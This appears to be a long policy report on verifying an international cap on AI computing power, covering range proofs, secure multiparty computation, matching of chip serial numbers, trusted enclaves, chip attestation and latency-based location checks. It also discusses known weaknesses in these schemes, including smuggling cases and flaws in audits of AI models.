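As with bands, though, the verifier can't tell how large a hidden site would have to be to break the cap. The state could give her a rough idea by proving that its total lies between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000. As Christ and colleagues explain, this takes two range proofs, one showing that the total minus the lower limit isn't negative and one showing that the upper limit minus the total isn't. The agreement should set the limits in advance, because a verifier who could keep choosing new ones could work out the exact total by halving the range about 20 times.

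### How large and how slow are the proofs?

A Bulletproof for a 32-digit binary number takes 610 bytes. Bünz and colleagues made one in 15 milliseconds on a laptop and checked it in 2.4 milliseconds. By their formulas, the digit-by-digit method would take about 4,100 bytes. Bulletproofs are smaller because they treat the digits as a list and repeatedly fold it in half, so doubling the number of digits adds only about 64 bytes. The invented country needs six range proofs, one for each operator and one for the headroom. A combined proof with room for eight would take 803 bytes.

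Christ and colleagues compare Bulletproofs with the alternatives. These are their figures for 32-digit numbers.

| System | Size in bytes | Time to make | Time to check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 610 | 6.3 ms | 1.4 ms | Needs discrete logarithms to stay hard |
| Sharp | 335 | 1.0 ms | 0.7 ms | Weaker guarantee of honesty |
| BFGW with KZG | 576 | 9.6 ms | 5.7 ms | Trusted setup |
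| Groth16 | 192 | 31–34 ms | 4 ms | Trusted setup |
| HashWires | 231 | 0.003 ms | 0.002 ms | Trusted issuer |
| ALS, based on lattices | 5,900 | Not given | Not given | Larger proofs |

(The Sharp times come from a different computer.)

A trusted setup is a preparatory step that uses secret numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Rival governments could run the step jointly, but each might suspect the other of keeping a copy. HashWires is extremely fast but works only if a trusted authority made the commitments, so a custodian would have to see the figures first. Christ and colleagues recommend Bulletproofs and related proof systems when a trusted setup is undesirable.

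These differences would matter little for a declaration made every 90 days. Digital currencies need tiny proofs because thousands of computers store each one, but a verifier could easily handle a proof a thousand times as large.

### Why proofs about AI cost so much more

A cap proof covers only a handful of numbers, while a proof that a company trained or ran an AI model as it described has to account for every intermediate result in the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) through a 13-billion-parameter model takes almost 15 minutes on a data-centre chip. That is over 50,000 times as long as Bünz and colleagues needed for a range proof on a laptop.

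Proving training is harder still. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 90-day training run would take about 250 years on the same hardware. Xia and colleagues measured larger slowdowns in their own tests, of up to 11,100 times.

Proofs about running a model now require much less computation than they used to. The fastest system in the survey, from the company Attestable, handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. Proofs of whole training runs are still far off, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists them among the tools that are most needed for treaty verification and least mature. A state could therefore prove that it is under a limit on chips long before it could prove how it used those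 chips.

### The exchanges that proved they were solvent

Cryptocurrency exchanges already use similar proofs. Customers want to know that an exchange has enough coins to repay them all. Bünz and colleagues describe Provisions, a 2015 protocol that lets an exchange prove this without revealing anyone's balance. Each account needs a range proof, because a fake customer with a negative balance would make the exchange's debts look smaller. For an exchange with two million customers, the range proofs took up more than 13 gigabytes. Bulletproofs would shrink them to under 2 kilobytes, though the commitments would still need 62 megabytes.

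Simpler proofs spread after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Several rivals published "proofs of reserves", and Binance added zero-knowledge proofs to its own in 2023. That March, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warned investors not to rely on such reports. It said they didn't address an exchange's liabilities or show whether it had borrowed the assets just for the report. The reports also covered only a single moment, so the exchange could move the coins the next day.

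A government could use the borrowing trick in reverse by sending chips abroad shortly before the declaration date and bringing them back afterwards. The 14-day transfer notices in the MIRI draft would make this harder for declared chips.

An exchange's customers can check that their own balances are among the committed debts, and they have good reason to complain if they aren't. A compute declaration lacks this safeguard, because an operator that the government leaves out may welcome the omission. Cloud customers could in theory check that the data centre they use is on the list, but many don't know which building runs their work, let alone how many chips it holds.

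### Valid proofs of false figures

Like a hash commitment, a cap proof can't show that the committed figures are true or that none is missing. If A understates its capacity in North, or C leaves out its second site, every check still succeeds. The verifier also needs a way to tie the commitments to real chips.

A valid proof can also mislead if the statement it proves isn't quite the one people care about. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes that certify an AI model's accuracy or fairness without revealing the model. They produced a model that was certified as over 99% accurate on the auditor's data but scored under 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

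The cryptography in these schemes worked as designed. Their weak point was the assumption that good audit results would carry over to later use. That assumption can fail if the company knows the audit data in advance, so Luck and colleagues recommend testing each model on fresh data that is independent of it. Committing to chip figures before the draw for inspections serves the same purpose.

Xia and colleagues give two more examples. A company can prove that it ran a model of the advertised size even if it chose the weights so that most of the calculation does nothing. In one publicly released proving program, the researchers could change the model's weights and the proof still passed, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

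A cap proof also depends on assumptions like these. It uses an agreed table of how much computing power each chip type counts for. If new software doubled the useful speed of one type, the country could pass every proof with far more real capacity than the negotiators intended. The verifier's software could also contain a mistake like the one Miller found. Balan and colleagues note that no standard for zero-knowledge proofs is widely adopted, so the parties would have to agree on their own specification and have experts on both sides examine it.

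### If discrete logarithms become easy

Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs both depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. A large quantum computer could compute them, and so could anyone who found a good enough new method. The declared figures would stay secret, but a state over the cap could forge a proof that it was under it.

Even if someone learned to compute discrete logarithms in 2040, a commitment from 2027 would still hide its figure, because every possible figure would fit it equally well. The range proofs would not reveal the figures either. The danger is that a spy could record the messages operators send to the government today, which contain the figures, and decrypt them once their encryption fails.

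A state that knew the discrete logarithm of h could open its commitments to any figures it liked and forge proofs about them. Balan and colleagues explain that cryptographers call this kind of proof an "argument" because it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. If a method for finding the logarithm were first discovered in 2040, inspections from 2027 would still count, but any record from 2027 that was still sealed would be worthless as evidence. A state that had the method in 2027 could cheat immediately, and its forged proofs would look exactly like real ones.

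No commitment can permanently guarantee both that a figure stays secret and that it can't be changed. If a commitment fits every possible figure equally well, it can be opened to a false one, and someone with unlimited computing power could work out how. Pedersen compares his scheme, which guarantees secrecy, with an earlier one that prevents even such a cheat from changing the data but relies on an assumption for secrecy. Operators would probably prefer Pedersen's scheme, and verifiers the earlier one.

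A state could also publish a hash commitment to each record together with the random number used in its Pedersen commitment. It then couldn't change a sealed record after discrete logarithms became easy to compute, unless the hash function had failed too. The hash commitments wouldn't expose a state that could already forge the cap proof when it made the declaration.

### Elliptic curves or hashes?

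Some proof systems avoid discrete logarithms and rely only on hash functions. A quantum computer would weaken a good hash function somewhat but, as far as anyone knows, wouldn't break it.

| | Elliptic curves (Pedersen, Bulletproofs) | Hash functions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden figures | Multiply the commitments | Prove the whole calculation |
| Proof size | Under 1 kilobyte for a range proof | Often hundreds of kilobytes or more |
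| Known quantum attack | Yes | Only a partial one |
| Secrecy if the assumption fails | Old figures stay hidden | Old figures may be exposed |
| Honesty if the assumption fails | Forgery becomes possible | Forgery becomes possible |

(For hashes, a failure like SHA-1's threatens only honesty. Old figures are at risk only if someone learns to reverse the function.)

Since hashes can't be added up like Pedersen commitments, the state has to prove the hashing itself. It would show that it knows eight records that produce the published root of its Merkle tree and whose figures add up to no more than the cap. Such a proof would work directly on the sealed inventory from the previous section. Bünz and colleagues needed about 20 seconds to prove that they knew the input to one SHA-256 hash. A tree with eight short records has 15 hashes, so at that speed the proof would take about five minutes. (They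 used Bulletproofs for this, so it would still depend on discrete logarithms. A hash-based proof would not.)

Xia and colleagues compared the two kinds of commitment on one block of an AI model. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large, at 6.6 megabytes, but took a third less time to make and 60% less time to check. The two versions also used different number systems, so the hashes may not explain the whole difference.

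A third option is to base the proof on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its security comes from lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. The smallest lattice range proof in the survey by Christ and colleagues is 5,900 bytes, nearly ten times the size of a Bulletproof but still a small file. Many lattice commitments can hide only small values, and a sum can exceed that limit, so the state would need extra steps to prove its total.

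### The warning of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The joint statement says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and aren't an immediate threat to the public. It doesn't name the algorithms, and the companies won't publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. They are also restricting access to the research, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

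According to the statement, the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Nobody outside a small group knows whether elliptic curves are affected. If they are, figures already hidden in Pedersen commitments remain safe, but a verifier can trust a new cap proof only to the extent that it believes the state doesn't have the method. The companies reported their findings to the US government, so under a US-China agreement, Chinese inspectors would have good reason to reject any American proof that relied on an algorithm the statement might cover.

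The assurance doesn't extend automatically to post-quantum range proofs, because NIST's standards cover encryption and digital signatures, not commitments or zero-knowledge proofs. But the ALS range proof relies on the same family of lattice problems as NIST's main standards, and one of the signature standards uses only hash functions. Starting with lattice-based or hash-based proofs seems the better choice for an agreement that negotiators have yet to write. The proofs would be larger and the software less mature, but the state would have 90 days to make each one.

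## Can firms produce a national total without showing anyone their figures?

To prove that it is under a cap, a government needs its operators' total and the sum of their random numbers, but not any single operator's figure. Operators can compute both sums themselves using secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Adding up chips is about the easiest task for this method, and Danish farmers used it for a harder one in 2008.

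### Adding three figures in pieces

In thousands of H100-equivalents, the three operators with sites in North have 300 (A), 100 (B) and 20 (E). Each splits its figure into three random pieces, called shares. The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000 (the modulus), so only the last three digits of a sum are kept. A picks 512 and 641 at random and then needs 147 as its third share, because 512 + 641 + 147 = 1,300, which wraps to 300. It keeps the first share and sends the second to B and the third to E. B and E split their own figures in the same way.

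| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by E | Sum | After wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's figure | 512 | 641 | 147 | 1,300 | 300 |
| Shares of B's figure | 274 | 908 | 918 | 2,100 | 100 |
| Shares of E's figure | 735 | 86 | 199 | 1,020 | 20 |
| **Subtotal after wrapping** | **521** | **635** | **264** | **1,420** | **420** |

Each operator adds up the column it holds and announces only the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 1,420, which wraps to 420, so North has 420,000 H100-equivalents.

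The only share of A's figure that B has seen is 641. B learns nothing about A's figure from it, because whatever that figure is, the other two shares could make up the difference. Cryptographers call this method additive secret sharing. Real systems use a modulus far larger than any possible total, so the total never wraps around.

B and E could work out A's figure by pooling their own and subtracting them from the total. No protocol could prevent this, because it is possible with any total of three figures. If all five operators took part, three that colluded would learn only the combined total of the other two.

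When there are many participants, they usually send their shares to a few servers instead of to one another. With additive shares on three servers, an attacker needs all three to read a figure, but if one server is lost, the sum can't be computed. Shamir's method, which hides a number in points on a line, lets any two of the three servers compute the sum, but any two could also combine their shares to read every figure.

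### Participants who break the rules

So far, everyone has followed the instructions, even if some were curious about what they saw. Cryptographers call such participants semi-honest. Suppose instead that E announces 164 when its true subtotal is 264. The others conclude that North has 320,000 H100-equivalents and see no sign of an error. E can work out the real total by adding back the 100 it took off.

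Stronger protocols detect altered shares. In one common design, each share carries a tag calculated with a key that no single participant holds. A participant who alters a share can't produce the matching tag, so the computation stops. This takes more messages and more computing. If half or more of the participants may cheat, one of them can still learn the result and quit before the others receive it.

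For a compute declaration, the commitments from the previous section provide a less demanding check. The operators run the joint sum twice, once on their capacities and once on the random numbers in their Pedersen commitments. They send the subtotals only to the government, so they don't learn the total themselves. The government learns that the total is 1,000,000 and that the random numbers add up to R. It then checks that the product of the five published commitments equals g^1,000,000 × h^R. A false subtotal from E would fail this check, but the government couldn't tell from the failure who was to blame. If the check succeeds, the government has what it needs for the headroom proof without seeing any operator's figure.

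### Beets, pay and tax records

Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beets and sold them to one company, Danisco. When the EU cut its support for sugar, the farmers needed a national auction to trade their delivery contracts. A bid reveals a good deal about a farm's finances, so farmers didn't want Danisco to run the auction and perhaps use the bids in later price talks. Danisco administered the contracts and insisted on having a role in the auction. Hiring a consultancy to run it would have been expensive.

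*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the solution. Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers' own project each ran one of three servers. Each bidder's computer split the bid into shares by Shamir's method and encrypted them. On 14 January 2008, a representative of each organisation plugged in a USB stick with a secret key, and three laptops computed the price at which supply met demand. The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tonnes of production rights. Talviste, of the Estonian company Cybernetica, lists this auction first in a survey of joint computations on real data.

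Each bid gave a quantity for each of 4,000 possible prices, so the laptops handled about 9 million numbers. Each server could add its own shares without contacting the others. Comparing hidden supply with hidden demand was harder, but each comparison halved the range of prices, so the servers needed only about 12. The researchers chose not to time the real auction. In tests with random bids on the same laptops, an auction with 500 farmers took no more than 15 minutes, and one with 3,000 took less than an hour and a half.

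The design assumed semi-honest servers. Any two organisations could have pooled their shares and read every bid, but none of the three seriously suspected the others of cheating. They also had a practical reason to like the system, because no single organisation held the bids and so none would be responsible for a leak. American and Chinese negotiators are unlikely to start with that much trust in each other.

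The researchers also considered removing the names from the bids and letting one party see the rest. They rejected this because Danisco could have learned a lot about the market even from anonymous bids. This approach would work worse for chips, since A could be identified by its size on any anonymous list.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, measured the gap between men's and women's pay with a joint computation. Employers had pledged to contribute data but were wary of showing anyone their payroll figures. Researchers at Boston University built a web page where staff typed in pay totals by job category, sex and race. The browser split each number into two shares, one for the university and one for the council. The 2016 round covered 69 employers with about 112,600 workers, and the 2017 round covered 114 employers with about 167,000.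 Persuading company lawyers and designing a form that staff could fill in correctly without help were harder than adding the shares, which is trivial for a computer.

Estonia's example involved far more data. In 2015, researchers wanted to know whether university students who took jobs were less likely to graduate on time. They had to link about half a million education records with ten million tax records, which the two agencies couldn't simply pool. Cybernetica's software split both databases among three servers, run by two government IT bodies and Cybernetica. Matching hidden records is much slower than adding hidden numbers, and the job took days. The agencies also needed an opinion from the data protection authority, contracts among themselves and an agreed list of calculations the servers could run. The analysts had to write their programs without seeing any of the records.

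An earlier Estonian project is probably closer to what chip operators would need. Seventeen technology firms compared figures such as profits and labour costs in 2011. Their trade association acted as convener, and three of its members ran the servers. Chip operators would need a convener too, and they would have to agree on a date for counting chips and a table for converting them into H100-equivalents.

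Banks have even more information to keep from one another. Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed in 2012 that banks calculate their combined risks without revealing their individual figures, so that regulators could see whether too many had made the same bet. They illustrated the idea with the property loans of three large American banks. But bank regulators can already demand the underlying data, so they have less reason to adopt such a system.

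### Matching serial numbers

Private set intersection can show whether two countries have declared the same chip, which a joint total can't. It finds the entries that their lists have in common and hides the others, although each side usually learns how long the other's list is.

Each of the two countries hashes its serial numbers, picks a secret number, and raises the hashes to that power. Swapping the hashes alone would not protect the serial numbers, because they follow a pattern and are easy to guess.

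This example uses the toy arithmetic from the previous section, which keeps the remainder after division by 23. The example serial number hashes to 2, the first country's secret is 3 and the second's is 5.

1. The first country sends 2³ = 8. The second raises this to the power of 5 and gets 32,768, which leaves 16.
2. The second country sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The first raises this to the power of 3 and gets 729, which also leaves 16.

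The order of the powers doesn't affect the result, so a chip on both lists ends up as the same number, and a chip on only one list matches nothing. If one country shuffles the other's list before returning it, the other learns only how many chips match, not which ones.

For two lists of a million chips each, the countries would need about four million of these calculations between them. An ordinary laptop can do tens of thousands a second, so the comparison would take a few minutes. A match could mean that only one of the two governments had recorded a transfer, or that someone had copied real serial numbers onto undeclared chips.

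Comparing a chip maker's shipments with its buyers' declarations would be even more useful, because it could reveal chips missing from the declarations. Suppose a maker's records show that it sent 264,000 chips to the invented country, but only 250,000 of them appear in the country's declaration. The government would have to explain whether the other 14,000 were broken, resold or hidden. Unlike a proof about declared figures, this comparison gives the verifier evidence about whether the declaration is complete. The maker wouldn't learn where the matched chips are, and operators wouldn't see one another's purchases. But the maker would have to keep honest records, and a smuggled chip would appear in them as a sale to some other country. To find it, the verifier would have to compare the shipments with every country's declaration.

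*ExTRUST* (2023) proposes something similar between states for a more secret kind of stockpile. Intelligence agencies collect exploits, which are ways of breaking into software through flaws that its makers often don't know about. Several states would compare their collections pair by pair (45 pairs for ten states) in a joint computation, as a step towards reducing the stockpiles. No existing protocol did this for many states at once, so *ExTRUST* includes a new one.

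Either side could abuse the matching process by adding guessed serial numbers to its list. A country that entered every plausible serial number would learn which chips the other had. The rules could limit the length of the lists, or the chipmaker could sign each serial number so that the computation excluded any entry without a signature.

The version with secret powers also has a weakness that Pedersen commitments don't share, because its secrecy depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Someone who saved the messages and later learned to compute discrete logarithms could find the other country's secret number and test every possible serial number. Given the warning of December 2026, an agreement should use a version based on different mathematics.

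### Are two countries within an agreed ratio?

Two rivals might agree that neither will have more than one and a half times as much computing power as the other. They could check this without disclosing either total. If the totals are X and Y, the joint computation tests whether 3Y − 2X and 3X − 2Y are both at least zero, and outputs only "yes" or "no".

Suppose the invented country has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and its rival has 1,400,000. The two results are 200,000 and 2,200,000, so the answer is yes. If the rival had 1,600,000, one result would be −200,000 and the answer would be no. Two computers could do this calculation in well under a second. No outsider has to take part, so each country needs to trust only its own machine, its own program and the mathematics.

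The invented country still learns from a yes that its rival's total is between about 667,000 and 1,500,000. By repeating the test with false totals, it could find the exact figure in about 20 attempts. Each country should therefore commit to its total before the test, and the agreement should allow one test per declaration. With only two participants, either can also see a no and quit before the other learns the result, so the rules would have to treat quitting as a no.

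### A computer that both sides trust

A more obvious solution is to give the secrets to one computer, which outputs the answer and is then wiped. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with a commercial AI model. Google DeepMind wanted to keep the workings of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model secret, and the industry group MLCommons wanted the same for its safety test questions. Both sent their material to a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud, which released only overall results. A second test used questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

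An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending any data, each side requests an attestation from the chip, which is a signed statement that includes a hash of the software running in the enclave. Each side can build the software from its public source code and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation. For two countries comparing totals, the program would take the two totals, print one word and shut down.

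Trask and colleagues state that the protection fails if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company work together against the users. In their test, Google supplied both the cloud and the model, so MLCommons depended heavily on the chip makers. This arrangement would not reassure a Chinese ministry, because Google, Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. Accidental flaws can be just as damaging. The ÆPIC Leak, for example, let attackers extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations using software alone. Taking a chip apart isn't a complete answer either, because a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable opponent.

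Harack and colleagues would therefore surround the hardware with physical controls. Their neutral data centre would stand in a country aligned with neither side, and normally nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory on its own. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no public, robust solution to the security problems. Scher and Thiergart rate a similar facility as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to six years. They suggest that staff could live on site with little outside contact, but add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough.

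Both of these proposals are for jobs that need powerful chips, such as testing AI models or repeating parts of a training run, but adding up five numbers can be done on a much simpler chip. Harack and colleagues note that rivals could jointly make simpler, older kinds of chip, while the most advanced ones are almost impossible to verify once built. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser used the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple II, to build a device for checking nuclear warheads. Because the chip was designed some 40 years earlier, it is very unlikely to contain anything meant to sabotage an arms inspection. Two governments could buy 20 such machines, take 19 apart for inspection and use the last one to compare their totals.

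| | Joint computation | Trusted computer |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds all the figures? | Nobody | The machine, briefly |
| How could they leak? | Enough holders of shares collude | Hidden functions, software flaws or tampering |
| What could make the answer wrong? | A participant cheats and the protocol has no check | Someone changes the machine or its program |
| Whom must a participant trust? | Its own computer and enough of the other holders | The chip's maker and the people guarding it |
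| What suits it best? | Sums, matches and simple comparisons | Large jobs, such as testing AI models |

Bogetoft and colleagues preferred joint computation to a single secure machine, even assuming nobody could break into the machine. Someone would still have to install, update and administer a machine that receives everyone's figures, and the parties would have to agree on who. They suggested that each participant use secure hardware to protect its own server in a joint computation. A spy would then have to defeat several different machines, which could come from different countries.

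Joint computation seems the better choice for a national total, because the sum is so simple that a trusted computer would save little effort. A trusted computer makes more sense if the verifier also wants to check how operators used their chips.

### Few firms, false figures and a curious government

Under either design, the total itself can still reveal a firm's figure. B could subtract its own figure from the joint sum for North and come close to A's. But the computation could apply the statisticians' p% rule before releasing any total. An official normally has to see every figure to apply that rule, whereas the computation would test the figures without showing them to anyone and print "withheld" for North.

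False inputs are a bigger problem, because a joint computation, like a cap proof, can't verify that a figure is true. Secrecy also hides honest mistakes. An official with a spreadsheet would notice if E reported 50 instead of 50,000, but in a joint computation nobody else sees E's entry. The program can reject figures outside a plausible range, or compare each figure with the operator's previous entry and prompt the operator to confirm any large change.

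Operators should also commit to their inputs before the computation starts, so that inspectors can check that the number they find at a site matches the one used in the total.

The government may want to see its own firms' figures anyway, since it has to answer for the declaration and can't easily arrange inspections without knowing roughly how many chips to expect at each site. An operator that refused to tell its own government might also seem to be hiding something. Within one country, then, operators could compute the total jointly and still have to show their government their figures.

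The method has better prospects where no single authority can demand all the data. Small countries that publish a joint total with their neighbours could compute it this way, with each government seeing only its own firms' figures. Cloud companies could also add up how much computing power they rent to one AI developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle might each refuse to hand over a customer list, as TSMC did in 2021, but agree to a calculation that would reveal only the developer's total to the government.

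## How can a cryptographic declaration be tied to real chips?

A cap proof can pass verification even if the government made up the figures behind it. Evidence that operator A actually has 264,000 chips in its halls in North must come from the chips themselves, or from the people who made, shipped or sealed them.

The evidence a verifier needs depends on what is being concealed. A smuggler who has sent chips abroad must make it appear that he still has them, while a state that exceeds its cap must hide chips it has. A chip's response to a verifier's query proves that the chip exists, but a state can keep hidden chips from responding, and the verifier will notice only if she knows how many chips should respond. Much of the recent work on tracking chips is about smuggling, so its methods need a reliable list of chips before they can help verify a cap.

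### Serial numbers and shipment records

The chip maker's own list is the best starting point. Nvidia can record the serial number and first buyer of every chip it sells, but chips soon become harder to trace. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors that supply many small resellers. They rate the effectiveness of checking shipping documents as low, partly because sellers can forge the documents.

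The records contain most of what A wants to keep from B, but the supplier already has them. The new risk would come from passing them to a verifier.

Serial numbers are also easy to copy. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers to hide from inspectors that the real ones were gone.

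Genuine chips can pass an inspection and then be secretly moved. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Inspectors checking serial numbers during the visit could have found that they all matched.

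Avellar and Grunewald suggest recalling chips at random. The owner would receive a serial number and have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would examine it. The deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip back from another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, A already replaces about 1,200 of its chips in North every year, so recalling another hundred would add little work. But A might not want to reinstall a chip that a foreign government had kept for two days.

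### A secret key in each chip

Recent AI chips have an identity that is much harder to copy than a sticker. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret number, the private key, into each chip. It then signs a certificate linking the matching public key to, for example, an H100. The maker uses a root key, which normally stays offline, to certify a second key, and uses that second key to sign the chips' certificates. A verifier who knows the root public key can check the whole chain of certificates.

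To test a chip,

1. the verifier sends it a fresh random challenge;
2. the chip signs the challenge and a hash of the firmware it is running;
3. the verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, then follows the certificates up to the root.

The signed reply is an attestation. Nobody can replay an old one, because each challenge is new. The attestation proves that something holding the private key of a genuine H100 was switched on at the time of the challenge, but it doesn't show where that device is or who owns it.

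A dummy server can't pass this test. If 5% of A's claimed chips were dummies, 100 random challenges would have a 99.4% chance of selecting at least one. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

Ordinary attestation protects A's secrets poorly. Each certificate identifies one chip, so a verifier who collected all the replies would in effect have A's list of serial numbers. She could also see from the firmware hashes which machines lacked the latest security fix.

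The hardware for tying a declaration to real chips is already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes keys that Nvidia fuses into each H100 at the factory, and a start-up process that checks the maker's signature on the firmware. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 has also passed FIPS 140-3, a US government test for cryptographic hardware, at Level 2 of four. Level 2 requires physical tampering to leave visible evidence, and the higher levels add stronger defences.

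Under a compute agreement, the most likely attacker is the state that physically holds the chips. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from what its protection covers, and that researchers have demonstrated practical breaks at low cost.

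A state that extracted a chip's key could move the chip to a hidden site and use the key to answer remote location checks from an ordinary computer. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem for such checks.

### Fingerprints in the silicon

A key is harder to steal if it isn't stored. When a memory cell receives power but no data, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. These differences arise by accident in the factory, and even the maker can't reproduce them. The pattern across thousands of cells is a fingerprint, which engineers call a physical unclonable function, or PUF.

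Heat and age change a few cells, so two readings are never quite the same. For example, two readings of 1,000 cells on the same chip might differ in 50 places, while readings from two different chips would differ in about 500. Error-correcting software can remove the small differences and turn the pattern into a stable key, which exists only while the chip is on.

A chip's fingerprint, produced by a physical unclonable function (PUF), shows that the chip is the one its maker measured at the factory, and it reveals nothing else about the firm. But the chip's own circuits report the fingerprint, so a verifier has to trust them. Researchers have also trained software to predict the responses of some kinds of PUF.

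Smartcards and other small security chips already use the method. For AI chips, *Hardware-Level Governance* mentions it only as a possibility that needs more research on security and feasibility.

### Seals and tags

Nuclear inspectors have long had to identify objects that can't sign messages. They use tags, which identify an object from the outside, and seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. In one American tag designed for arms control, technicians paint clear resin full of reflective crystals onto the object and photograph the patch under light from several angles. A forger can't easily arrange new crystals in the same pattern, and peeling off the patch disturbs the pattern.

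Seals would suit crates of spare chips, which can't answer a challenge until someone installs them. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the crate since the last check, and it reveals almost nothing about the owner's business. An inspector would still need to see real chips go into the crate before it is sealed.

Sealing working servers would be more awkward because, at the replacement rate above, technicians at A's site in North would swap about three chips a day and break a seal each time. Avellar and Grunewald describe two other tools from nuclear sites. One is a camera in a casing that shows signs of tampering. The other combines cameras with laser scanners that detect anything crossing a boundary around the guarded items. Both would show a verifier more of A's daily operations than a seal would.

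Inspectors have used seals on nuclear material for decades. Seals for AI servers would probably need their own design and testing, because a server rack has far more openings than a drum of uranium.

### How far away is the chip?

A verifier can also use a chip's key to limit where the chip could be. She sends a challenge from a server at a known location (a landmark) and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, so the true limit is usually nearer 400 kilometres. Using several landmarks narrows the area further.

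A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be congested or the operator may have delayed the reply. To show that a chip isn't in a forbidden country, its owner therefore has to show that it is close to a landmark far enough from that country.

Avellar and Grunewald write that an operator could cheat by lengthening the delay with a roundabout route, shortening it with unusually fast private links, or taking control of a landmark and falsifying the times. They suggest dense networks of landmarks near the places where diversion is most likely, and a register that assigns each chip to a location.

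The method is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance* puts the cost of several dozen landmarks at under $1 million over several years. Citing the same underlying study, Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for firmware development plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The top figure, $12.5 million a year, is 1% of what A's 24,000 newer chips cost.

If the landmarks are widely spaced, a chip's reply reveals its region but not its building, which is less specific than the addresses in the MIRI register. The timing of first replies could still expose A's purchases, as the timing of a stream of commitments could, unless every chip replied on one fixed day each quarter.

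### Products and laws for location checks

Researchers have built a basic prototype for H100s, and Nvidia now has a product. Its Fleet Intelligence software judges whether chips are in authorised places from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.)

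Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count. The software also tracks the health of customers' machines and lets customers view their whole fleet. If Nvidia, a neocloud's main supplier, can see the same data, it will know how many of the neocloud's chips are working when the two next negotiate prices.

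The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in mid-November Congress was considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

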